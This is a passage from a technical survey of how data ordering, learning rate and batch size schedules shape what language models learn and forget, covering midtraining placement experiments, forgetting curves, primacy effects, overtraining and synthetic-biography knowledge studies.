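*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) is the most thorough test of timing so far, with more than 250 runs on two models. The researchers first trained an ordinary ("dense") model with 630 million parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, and a mixture-of-experts model with 2.99 billion parameters on 40 billion. In the mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains 64 small subnetworks, and each token passes through 8 of them.

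The researchers then continued training on web text and FineMath. The dense model received 21 billion more tokens, of which 10, 25 or 47.75 percent were mathematics. Within each comparison, the runs started from the same parameters and used the same amounts of web text and mathematics. Only the arrangement of the data and the learning rate schedule differed.

In most runs, the researchers trained on web text alone, then switched to batches with a fixed share of mathematics. If mathematics makes up a fraction $f$ of all the tokens and a share $\gamma$ of the second stage, the switch comes at step $T(1-f/\gamma)$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. Replaying web text in the second stage therefore means starting the mathematics earlier. With 10,000 steps and a 10 percent mathematics budget, pure mathematics fills the last 1,000 steps. If mathematics is only 20 percent of each batch and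 replayed web text is the rest, the second stage takes up the last 5,000.

Changing the learning rate schedule reversed the result. The table shows the mixture-of-experts model's final loss on held-out mathematics after training on 4 billion more tokens, a quarter of which were mathematics.

| Learning rate | Mathematics spread evenly | Mathematics alone at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.637 | 1.618 |
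| Decaying throughout | 1.635 | 1.734 |

Moving the mathematics data to the end of training lowered the loss by 0.019 when the learning rate was constant and raised it by 0.099 when the learning rate decayed. The researchers ran six other setups three times each, with different examples or a different order, and the final losses varied by less than 0.005.

The reversal also appeared when the researchers started from earlier versions of the pretrained model, when they trained for longer, and when they used the dense model. Under decay, the dense model did best with a moderate share of mathematics in the second stage (20, 40 and 70 percent for the three budgets). But at the largest budget, the share hardly mattered under decay, since all the losses were within 0.007 of one another.

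Earlier in 2026, Kotha and Liang had found that replaying pretraining text lowers the final loss on the new material. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* confirms this for a learning rate that decays throughout, but finds the opposite for a constant one. At a constant rate, the arrangements that gave a lower loss on mathematics usually gave a higher loss on web text. Developers may therefore still want replay to preserve what the model already knows, even though the model learns the new material less well.

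### When should the learning rate fall?

A developer can also hold the learning rate constant at first and decay it later. The researchers tested this by fixing the data schedule and varying when the decay began. The table shows results for the dense model with the 10 percent budget. The third column, calculated from the schedules, is the sum of the learning rate over all steps, with each step weighted by its share of mathematics.

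| Mathematics | Learning rate | Total learning rate on mathematics | Final loss on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, last 1,000 steps | Constant | 0.50 | 1.5420 |
| Alone, last 1,000 steps | Decay over last 400 steps | 0.40 | 1.5156 |
| Alone, last 1,000 steps | Decay over last 1,000 steps | 0.26 | 1.5394 |
| Alone, last 1,000 steps | Decay over all 10,000 steps | 0.03 | 1.6790 |
| 20% share, last 5,000 steps | Decay over all 10,000 steps | 0.13 | 1.6108 |
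| 10% share, all 10,000 steps | Decay over all 10,000 steps | 0.26 | 1.6197 |

The first four rows have the same data schedule, yet their losses differ by as much as 0.163. When the decay ran over the whole stretch, the best rearrangement of the data lowered the loss by only 0.068. In this setup, the timing of the decay mattered more than the timing of the data.

The third and last rows have the same total learning rate on mathematics and the same final learning rate, but the loss is 0.080 lower with the mathematics at the end. This is some of the best evidence that late data count for more even when the optimizer acts equally strongly on early and late data. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of position, because the web text got a higher learning rate in the third row.

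The best schedule tested here kept the learning rate high when the mathematics arrived and lowered it only over the last 400 steps. The researchers ran 19 such sweeps, two of them with Python code instead of mathematics, across different budgets, training lengths and data schedules. In every sweep, the best decay they tried took up 10 to 40 percent of the time from the arrival of the new data to the end of training. It gave a lower loss than a constant rate, and a loss 0.009 to 0.066 lower than a decay that began as soon as the new data arrived.

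In some sweeps, the researchers raised the share of new data gradually from zero instead of switching abruptly. The best decay then covered about half the percentage it did with an abrupt switch, but it lasted about the same number of steps, because the gradual version takes twice as long to use the same amount of new data. In two sweeps with the mixture-of-experts model, the best decay lasted 119 steps with either method.

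After an abrupt switch, that model sent far too many tokens to a few of its subnetworks and took about 80 steps to recover. A gradual change largely avoided this, but its effect on the final loss was less consistent. With each version at its best tested decay, the gradual one had the lower loss after 4 billion tokens (1.6000 versus 1.6080). After 10 billion tokens, the abrupt one's loss was lower by 0.002, a difference too small to mean much.

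The general pattern is better supported than the exact percentages. Each sweep tested only a handful of decay lengths, mostly with one run per length, and all the sweeps started from two pretraining runs. The best length also differed between the two models, at 40 percent for the dense one and 20 percent for the mixture of experts after an abrupt switch. The researchers measured loss on held-out text and ran no benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the gain a user would notice.

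### A quadratic model of the reversal

The researchers explain the reversal with a model in which every loss is a quadratic bowl. Some directions in parameter space matter for both web text and mathematics, some only for web text, and some only for mathematics. Changing when the mathematics data appears in training affects the final loss on mathematics only through the mathematics-only directions, since both kinds of data train the shared directions equally well.

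Take one direction that matters only for mathematics, with curvature $a$ and a starting distance $\theta_0$ from its best value. Let $\gamma(t)$ be the share of mathematics at time $t$, and let $R(s)$ be the total learning rate on mathematics after time $s$:

$$R(s) = \int_s^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt.$$

The expected loss in this direction at the end of training is then

$$\frac{a}{2}\,\theta_0^2\,e^{-2aR(0)} \;+\; \frac{a v}{2}\int_0^T \eta(s)^2\,e^{-2aR(s)}\,ds,$$

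where $v$ is the strength of the gradient noise. The term on the left is what the model has yet to learn. It shrinks as the total learning rate on mathematics, $R(0)$, grows. The term on the right is the accumulated noise. Each step adds some, even a step on web text, and later training on mathematics removes it.

At a constant learning rate, rearranging a fixed amount of mathematics data leaves $R(0)$ the same and changes only the noise. Putting all of that data at the end makes $R(s)$ as large as possible at every moment, so it removes the most noise and gives the lowest loss.

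If the learning rate decays, moving some mathematics earlier increases $R(0)$, because the moved examples get larger steps. But it leaves less mathematics at the end to remove noise from the steps in between. When the decay is strong enough, the extra learning outweighs the remaining noise. With further assumptions about how the curvatures are distributed, the best plan has three stages: web text alone, then a mixture in which the share of mathematics rises as the learning rate falls, then mathematics alone. The researchers also prove that, under similar assumptions, if the budget is small and the run is long, the best decay begins after the mathematics starts.

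The earlier table shows this trade-off. When the learning rate decayed throughout training, spreading the mathematics data over all 10,000 steps gave it twice the total learning rate it got as 20 percent of the data in the last 5,000 steps, but the loss was slightly higher.

The model is simpler than real training in ways that matter for replay. It uses plain SGD without weight decay, and in the model, web text can degrade what has been learned about mathematics only by adding random noise. Real web text could directly interfere with that learning, or teach some mathematics itself. The model therefore explains why the best arrangement depends on the learning rate, but not how large the effect should be for a given pair of datasets.

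### When good data are only less noisy

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, start from a different idea of quality. In their theory, good and bad data teach the same thing, but bad data have noisier labels. They also hold the learning rate constant and control the noise through the batch size, since a larger batch averages out more of it. After training for a time $T$, the expected error is roughly proportional to

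$$T^{-s} + \eta\int_0^T K(T-t)\,\frac{\sigma^2(t)}{b(t)}\,dt.$$

Here $s$ is smaller for harder tasks, $\sigma^2(t)$ is the noise in the data at time $t$, and $b(t)$ is the batch size. The function $K$ gives the share of past noise that still affects the model and is largest for the most recent steps. The first term depends on how long training lasts but not on when the good data appear, because all the data carry the same signal.

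For a fixed batch size schedule, the good data should go wherever $K(T-t)/b(t)^2$ is largest. The batch size is squared because a large batch already averages out much of the noise, so clean data help it less, and because it also uses up more of the scarce good data in one step. With a constant batch size, the ratio is largest at the end, so late placement is best. If the batch size grows in proportion to $\sqrt{K(T-t)}$, the ratio is the same throughout, and the timing of the good data makes no difference.

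Increasing the batch size has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate, because both suppress noise at the end of training and reduce the influence of each late example. Under both theories, late placement is therefore best when batch size and learning rate stay constant. When the developer suppresses the late noise, late placement can lose its advantage in Zhu and colleagues' theory. In the quadratic model it can become harmful, because only the mathematics data can teach the mathematics and a low learning rate leaves some of it unlearned. Zhu and colleagues' theory is a better fit for a cleaner copy of ordinary web text, and the quadratic model is a better fit for a new subject.

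When Zhu and colleagues optimize batch size and timing together, they find that the best timing depends on how hard the task is. For easier tasks, the timing doesn't matter as long as the developer uses smaller batches for the good data. For harder ones, the good data should come late, with small batches until near the end of the run. Their resulting recipe for midtraining is to reduce the batch size when the good data arrive, keep it low, and raise it at the end.

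They tried the recipe on a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 108 billion tokens of midtraining data. Its average accuracy was 1.70 points higher than with warmup-stable-decay and 2.98 higher than with cosine decay. These comparisons concern how to train on the midtraining data, so they don't show whether that data should come late. The recipe resembles the best schedules in the 19 sweeps, which also let the new data have a strong effect at first and suppressed the noise only near the end.

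## What remains of the data a model saw first?

Training on later data can make a model lose what it learned first, which is called forgetting. Early data can also change a model in lasting ways that make later material harder to learn, which is called the primacy effect. Both can happen in the same network.

Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier data after training on later data. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in networks that learned one task after another. They called it catastrophic interference, though most researchers now say "catastrophic forgetting". The one-parameter example is an extreme case, since a hundred updates on B completely undo a hundred updates on A. A language model has far more parameters, so it has more room to keep both old and new material.

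### How fast does a language model forget a fact?

To measure forgetting during pretraining, researchers need facts that the model can't have seen before. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and resumed pretraining on its original data, adding the new passages to some batches. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either in the same words or in a new paraphrase each time.

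After each exposure, the model gave a higher probability to the right ending of a sentence from the passage. The probability then fell as training went on without the passage. With repeated exposures the gains added up, because the model hadn't lost all of one gain before the next arrived. Chang and colleagues measured the share of the total gain that remained $t$ steps after its peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell(t) - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}.$$

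Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the right ending. This share fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1}.$$

The model therefore loses the same share of the gain with each doubling of the time since the peak, so it forgets quickly at first and then more and more slowly. In the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, $a$ was 0.25 for sentences from passages repeated word for word and 0.21 for sentences from paraphrased passages. Exact repetition produced larger gains at first, but the two methods had reached a similar level by step 2,000. Paraphrasing didn't always slow forgetting. After 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, the model forgot conclusions that combined several sentences of a passage slightly faster with paraphrases ($a$ = 0.19) than with exact repetition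 (0.16).

Chang and colleagues extended these lines to the point where the gain would reach zero. They argue that if a fact recurs only at longer intervals than that, the model never accumulates enough to learn it, however long training lasts. This would help explain why models know common facts much better than rare ones. But the argument depends on the curve reaching zero. Although they call the curve a power law, the formula they fitted is a straight line in the logarithm, which must eventually reach zero. A true decaying power law would only approach zero, so the model could still build on a small remainder each time a rare fact recurred.

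Between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training, a fact's position affected forgetting mainly through the learning rate at that position. The version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens forgot passages repeated word for word more slowly than earlier versions did, but this advantage disappeared when Chang and colleagues trained all the versions at the same constant learning rate. Later versions also didn't gain more from each exposure.

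Batch size had a larger effect. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, each exposure raised the probability more, but the model lost the gain sooner. Measured in tokens, the estimated point of complete forgetting came dozens of times earlier.

### Replay, spare capacity and the size of the steps

The most direct remedy for forgetting is to replay earlier data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a model can generate this data itself. They trained a 2-million-parameter transformer on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding with a remainder. Under ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks as it learned each new one. When they had the model generate examples of the old tasks before each new one and trained it on these along with the new task's data, it no longer forgot them. The model evidently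 retained enough of its old training data to reproduce it, at least until training on the next task began.

Replay adds a second term to the loss,

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training protects the old material. The replay term can be the usual loss on old text, or it can be the KL divergence between the old model's predictions and the new model's. The choice matters when the replayed text isn't what the model originally learned from. Marek and colleagues taught a small chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Its pretraining data isn't public, so they replayed text from Olmo 3's corpus instead. With the usual loss, this caused more forgetting than no replay at all, perhaps because the text was itself new to the model. With the KL term, it almost eliminated forgetting.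 Text that the model had generated itself, starting from nothing but the marker for the beginning of a document, worked equally well with the KL term.

Replay can't help much if the model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on English and then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a KL penalty. After 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, the model could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. Larger models pretrained to the same loss forgot less, with or without replay, though replay reduced forgetting more than size did.

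The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets, even when the new data and the final loss are the same. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters each on conversations, using several constant learning rates. They compared the runs at the point where each reached the same loss on the conversations, and the models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities.

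To find out why, Rofin and colleagues studied single steps early in fine-tuning. As they lengthened a step, the change in the model's internal representations grew roughly in proportion, while the loss fell by less and less. A few large steps therefore disturb the representations more than many small ones that reach the same loss. Small steps take longer, but Marek and colleagues found that replay largely removes the need for them.

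### Erased or only unexpressed?

A model that stops giving the right answer may still hold the information. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 for ten passes over ten examples that gave it a new identity. Its safety score on a standard test of harmful requests dropped from 100 percent to 0. Ten examples are unlikely to have erased everything the model had learned from extensive safety training. The paper calls such losses spurious forgetting, and a little training on old examples can reverse them.

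In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) produced forgetting that reversed itself without further training on old examples. They trained a small transformer on biographies of invented people, each with facts such as a hometown and an employer. People in group A had answers from one half of the possible answers, and people in group B had answers from the other half. Once the model had learned all the facts, they fine-tuned it on new people only.

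When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model slowly forgot groups A and B alike. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of group A went through three phases:

1. It collapsed, well before the model had learned the new facts.
2. It partly recovered as the model learned them, although group A never reappeared.
3. It declined again, slowly and for good.

A researcher who tested the model only at the bottom of the collapse would have concluded that it had lost group A entirely.

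Palit and colleagues explain this with a two-layer network that stores facts as pairs of a key and a value. The value is the answer, and the key for fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

All keys share the part $\mu$, just as all questions about hometowns share most of their wording, while $e_i$ belongs to one fact alone. The network's first layer turns each key into an internal state, $h_i$. Because the keys overlap, training on new facts also moves the state of an old fact $a$. To a first approximation, it moves by

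$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their own states. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $a$. All the old facts move together, toward the half of the answers that the new facts use. The differences between them survive, but answers from the other half no longer win.

The recovery depends on normalization, a standard operation in transformers that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the part of the state that distinguishes one fact from another. Early in fine-tuning, this doesn't harm the new facts, because their distinguishing parts still favor wrong answers. Once those parts favor the right answers, the shift weakens their effect, and further training undoes it. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause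 the slow, lasting decline.

Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by intervening in the transformer. They calculated the average change that fine-tuning had made to the output scores across old facts of the same kind, and subtracted it. The collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained, which supported the explanation. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper, but the turning point came at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts, even when the number of steps needed to reach it varied by a factor of three.

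A follow-up experiment used a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, and tracked its accuracy on real facts that it had previously answered correctly. Accuracy collapsed and recovered as before when the model was fine-tuned on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, but it did not recover when the model was fine-tuned on real products and their manufacturers. A real product's name can be a clue to the type of company that makes it, such as a carmaker, so the common shift stays useful and training never reverses it.

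Even then, most of the lost facts were still in the model. Palit and colleagues took the total change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix and removed its strongest direction. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The model also lost some of the new facts, but it recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it knew the same number of new ones.

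The result comes from one pretrained model, and the invented people and real products differ in more than how predictable their answers are. The researchers also kept the new answers from overlapping with the answers to the old facts they tracked, which favors a common shift. When the answers do overlap, as in the experiment with both halves, forgetting may be slower but harder to reverse.

### Traces of the order itself

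Some experiments find traces of the order in which a model saw its data. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) fine-tuned a pretrained one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a set of documents repeated in a fixed order. The loss on each document rose after training moved on to others, as expected, but began to fall before the model returned to that document. Small networks didn't show this early drop in loss.

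The model also did better with the fixed order than with random shuffling on a test that scores each document just before training on it. This kind of recovery directly improves the score, so the result doesn't mean that the fixed order produced a better finished model. The document's loss might also have fallen because of updates on the documents just before it in the cycle, so the recovery doesn't prove that its contents had survived intact.

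*Fresh in memory* (2025) tests whether a model's internal activations reflect its training order. The researchers fine-tuned a model in stages, with different named entities in each, and then averaged its activations on test prompts for each stage. In all four runs they show, these averages lie on a straight line in the order of training. The order of the middle stages is the more informative result, because the researchers built the line's axis from the difference between the first and last stages, so those two were bound to end up apart.

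The axis seems to track how recently the model last saw an entity, and the same axis works across separate fine-tuning runs. The researchers suspect that it already existed in the pretrained model they all started from, and they don't expect models trained from scratch on different data to share it. The experiment shows that a model can carry information about when it learned something, in addition to what it learned. Because the experiment used separate training stages, it doesn't show that one could recover the order of a thoroughly shuffled pretraining run.

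### Early data that impairs later learning

In biology, a critical period is a time early in life when missing or distorted experience causes lasting damage. For example, an untreated cataract in infancy permanently impairs vision. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019), Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto reported a similar effect in image classifiers. They trained networks on blurred pictures and then switched to sharp ones. If the switch came too late, the networks never caught up with those trained on sharp pictures from the start.

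A related idea is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks as training goes on. As Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, most of the evidence comes from small models and reinforcement learning. Proposed causes include sharper curvature of the loss, larger parameters, and units that no longer respond to any input.

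Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, give the lasting effect of early data a precise definition. They train two models with $N$ parameters in two phases. In the first phase, one model trains on the target data and the other on different data. In the second phase, both train on the same mixture, mostly target data, with no reset of the parameters, the optimizer or the learning rate schedule. Primacy sensitivity is the gap in target loss that remains:

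$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[\ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{other}}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{target}}(t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta_{\text{other}}$ and $\theta_{\text{target}}$ are the parameters of the two models after $t$ steps, and $\ell$ is the loss on the target data or, for classifiers, the error rate. A positive value means that the different early data did lasting harm. Because training can't continue forever, Harwani and Zheng stopped when performance on the target had levelled off.

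The first experiments used simple image classifiers on three collections of small pictures, such as handwritten digits. The harmful early data was real pictures with random labels, which a network can only memorize. The first phase lasted 30,000 updates. The second lasted 120,000, and every fourth update in it used a new set of randomly labelled pictures.

Narrow networks that started with random labels ended up clearly worse than equally narrow ones that started with the real task. As the networks got wider, the gap shrank until it was almost gone. Narrow networks learned the real task well when it came first, so they weren't simply too small for it. Those that started with random labels had mostly forgotten the first set by the end. A network can therefore mostly forget its early data and still be affected by it.

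Harwani and Zheng propose that wide networks can learn the target with units they hardly used for the early data, while narrow networks have to reuse the same units. They compared the most active units after each phase, and the overlap generally shrank along with the impairment. This is only a correlation, and it weakened when they counted a smaller set of the most active units.

### Does the effect persist in language models?

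For language models, Harwani and Zheng used English text as the target and code, mathematics, German or Finnish as the alternative. They trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters at a constant learning rate. The first half of each run used either English or the alternative, and the second half was three quarters English and one quarter the alternative. At every size, models that started with the alternative finished with a higher loss on English than those that started with English. Unlike in the image networks, the effect didn't fade as the models got larger, which Harwani and Zheng attribute to training the larger models on more data.

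But the two runs in each comparison differed in dataset as well as order. The table gives the share of updates that used English, calculated from the training schedules. Its last row describes a remedy that Harwani and Zheng also tested.

| Condition | First half | Second half | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Alternative first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Alternative first, with early exposure to English | 30% | 82.5% | 56.3% |

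The model that started with English got more than twice as much English practice, so we would expect it to be better at English even if order made no difference. Harwani and Zheng say that each phase was largely long enough for the model to converge, which would make the extra practice less important. But the 1-billion-parameter model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, less than 1.5 bytes per parameter, and the 100-million-parameter model on about 3 bytes per parameter. Models trained on so little text usually still benefit from more. They also seem unlikely to have run short of capacity, since Marek and colleagues' much smaller model still had room for Spanish after 20 tokens per parameter.

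The image experiments are less open to this objection. Networks that started with random labels also got fewer updates on the real task in those experiments, 90,000 instead of 120,000. But the gap was the same at every width, and wide networks still caught up.

The remedy, which Harwani and Zheng call Exposure Therapy, is to show the model a little of the later data from the beginning. At each step, with a fixed probability, the training program replaces the scheduled batch with one from a small sample of that data. For the billion-parameter models, they sampled 10 percent of the English corpus, set the probability at 30 percent, and continued the replacements through both halves of training. Loss on English was lower in every comparison with models that had started on the alternative data without exposure. Average loss over both kinds of text was also lower, so any worsening on the other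 text didn't cancel out the improvement on English.

Exposure Therapy adds no text or training steps, but it repeats some examples more often. As the table shows, it raises the share of English updates from 37.5 to 56.3 percent. This makes the overall mixture more even, which probably helps on a test that weights the two kinds of text equally. A run with 56 percent English and no special timing would show how much of the benefit comes from early exposure.

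Developers more often start with broad English text and move to specialized material later, so Harwani and Zheng also reversed the order used in their main experiments. Early exposure generally still helped the model learn the later material. In one version, with 100-million-parameter models, they also removed all English from the second half of training. Early exposure then made almost no difference to the final loss on code and mathematics, though it still helped with German and Finnish. The trouble with code and mathematics in the main experiments may therefore come partly from having to keep learning English at the same time.

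### When more pretraining makes a model harder to fine-tune

Longer pretraining alone can also make a model harder to adapt. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned intermediate versions of OLMo-1B on a set of conversations. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse afterward. It scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions, and also did worse on tests of reasoning and general knowledge. Overall, it performed about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't see it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

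The versions of OLMo-1B came from one run with a falling learning rate, so the versions trained longer also had lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and let the rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the trained models' parameters. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more damage the same noise did. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

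A model of two linear layers helps to explain this. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to disturb. If the noise has variance $\gamma^2$ and the data have $d$ dimensions, the loss after adding noise changes by at least about

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma.$$

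Suppose $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.1. For a pattern of strength 0.5, the formula gives −0.2, so the pattern is worth learning. For a weak pattern of strength 0.05, it gives +0.0025, so it would have been better to stop training before the network learned that pattern. Larger disturbances make this point come earlier, which fits the finding that overtraining appears earlier with high fine-tuning learning rates. A lower rate can postpone the damage, but the model sometimes learns less of the new task.

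Longer pretraining changes the dataset, so these experiments don't test order. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* keeps the pretraining data the same and changes only the learning rate schedule. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, a constant rate gave a higher loss after pretraining than any schedule with decay. After fine-tuning, the constant-rate models scored highest, by 0.3 points at the smaller size and 1.1 at the larger. The researchers tried many fine-tuning learning rates for each model, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the reversal.

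The reversal also appeared when midtraining was added. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's average test scores, in points above or below the best schedule with decay at each stage.

| Pretraining rate | Midtraining rate | After midtraining | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| Constant | Decays to zero | 0.0 | −1.4 |
| Constant, then decays to a tenth | Constant | −5.0 | 0.0 |
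| Constant, then decays to a tenth | Decays to zero | −5.6 | −1.1 |

The schedule in the second row scores highest at the end of midtraining but is 2.5 points behind the constant rate after fine-tuning. A developer who chose the base model with the highest scores would therefore have ended up with a worse fine-tuned model. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 0.8 points, and it is unclear how much these numbers would vary between repeated runs. But the constant rate came out ahead in every setting the researchers tried, including one with 2 trillion tokens of pretraining.

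The proposed reason is sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. In a valley with curvature $a$, a plain gradient step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta a$. If $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step lands farther from the bottom, so a high learning rate keeps the model out of narrow valleys. When the rate falls, the model can settle into one. In the 1-billion-parameter models, decaying the rate produced two to three times the curvature that a constant rate did. Across the schedules, models with higher curvature tended to do worse after fine-tuning, though seven schedules are too few to establish the link.

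Rofin and colleagues likewise attribute overtraining to learning rate decay, which they say increases sharpness and so makes a model forget more during fine-tuning. This fits Marek and colleagues' experiments, in which small models pretrained to the same loss forgot less English when they later learned Spanish if their pretraining had used a higher learning rate. But the final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because all of Springer and colleagues' small models ended at a rate of zero and the longer-trained ones were still more fragile. Those models had also trained on far more text for their size, so some of them may have been running out of capacity.

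## Does it matter whether facts and skills are taught in pretraining or in fine-tuning?

A model can reproduce a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it, and later fine-tuning on similar questions may not help. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this using texts about invented people. They trained their models from scratch, so they knew exactly what data each one was trained on in each phase.

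### Memorizing a biography without being able to use it

Allen-Zhu and Li generated short biographies for 100,000 people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, always in that order. They also prepared six questions about each person, such as which university the person attended. They trained every model on all the biographies, but only on the questions about half of the people. They then tested the models on questions about the other half, which the models had to answer from the biographies.

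The researchers compared mixed training, in which the biographies and questions appeared together throughout, with the more conventional procedure, in which the model learned the biographies first and saw the questions only in fine-tuning. A model with 124 million parameters answered 86.6 percent of the test questions correctly with mixed training and 9.7 percent with the conventional procedure. More than half of the correct answers with the conventional procedure were birth dates.

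Too little training can't explain the failure. After pretraining, the model predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99 percent accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it answered nearly every question about the people in the fine-tuning set. Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same failure with a 682-million-parameter model, with up to 1,350 passes over the biographies, and with many fine-tuning settings. Some of those settings changed only a small part of the model, so forgetting during fine-tuning probably wasn't the cause either.

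The fixed order of the sentences explains much of the result. The employer always comes fifth, so in pretraining the model learns

$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major}).$$

A question gives only the name, so the model needs $p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$, which it never had to learn. By the fifth sentence, the model could even ignore the name, because almost no two people share both a birth date and a birth city.

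To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. The classifier for the person's employer was only about 2 percent accurate until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100 percent. The model had stored the fact, but had linked it to the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name alone.

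Repeating a person's biography with its sentences in different orders helps because the employer sometimes comes first, and the model then has to predict it from the name. Varying the wording also helps. The table shows accuracy on the test questions when the questions appeared only in fine-tuning.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
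| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

A single random order doesn't help, because the model still has only one text per person to memorize. With five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the biography.

Mixed training works for a similar reason. The questions make the model connect names directly to facts, at least for half of the people. The model learned the answers about those people first, then their biographies, then everyone else's biographies, and finally the answers to the test questions. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying old papers. So questions about some people changed how the model stored facts about others. Varied biographies had a similar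 effect. When only some people had them, accuracy also rose for people with a single biography.

The two procedures used the same biographies and questions, but not necessarily in the same amounts. In mixed training, questions made up 80 percent of the examples, and accuracy rose with their share. The comparison doesn't appear to control for the number of repetitions or the learning rate either. More fine-tuning probably wouldn't have closed the gap, though, since the model already answered the fine-tuning questions almost perfectly. So there is good evidence that the timing of the questions matters when each fact appears in only one text. It matters much less when each fact appears in varied texts, since a model can then reach 96.6 percent accuracy without training on any questions until fine-tuning.

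The main comparison doesn't show whether the questions had to come early in training or just at the same time as the biographies. Testing a model that first memorized the biographies and then trained on both together would help settle this.

### Does this hold for real text?

Well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings, which may be why language models can usually answer questions about them after ordinary fine-tuning. A fact that appears in one obscure document is more like a fact about a person with a single biography, so models may struggle to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend rewriting rare but important texts in several ways before pretraining, and adding question-answer data to pretraining instead of saving all of it for fine-tuning.

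They found similar results with more natural biographies written by Llama, where mixed training reached 77.7 percent. They also cite a 2024 study by Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues as confirmation. In that study, a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters learned more from new Wikipedia articles if it had first practiced answering questions about similar articles. This supports the finding on real text, though in continued training rather than pretraining from scratch.

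Varied texts don't make knowledge usable in every way. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) tested inverse search, or finding a person from facts about them. Accuracy was close to zero whatever the prompt, even when the models had stored the facts perfectly. GPT-4 showed similar weaknesses.

### The same text, early or late

A developer may also want a skill to survive further fine-tuning by someone else. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested how this depends on when the model learned the skill. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text and taught them about music using 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music text. They mixed a fraction $\lambda$ of the music text into pretraining and used the remaining $1-\lambda$ in a separate phase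 afterward, so every model saw each music text exactly once. Finally, they fine-tuned all the models on 200 million tokens of chemistry text.

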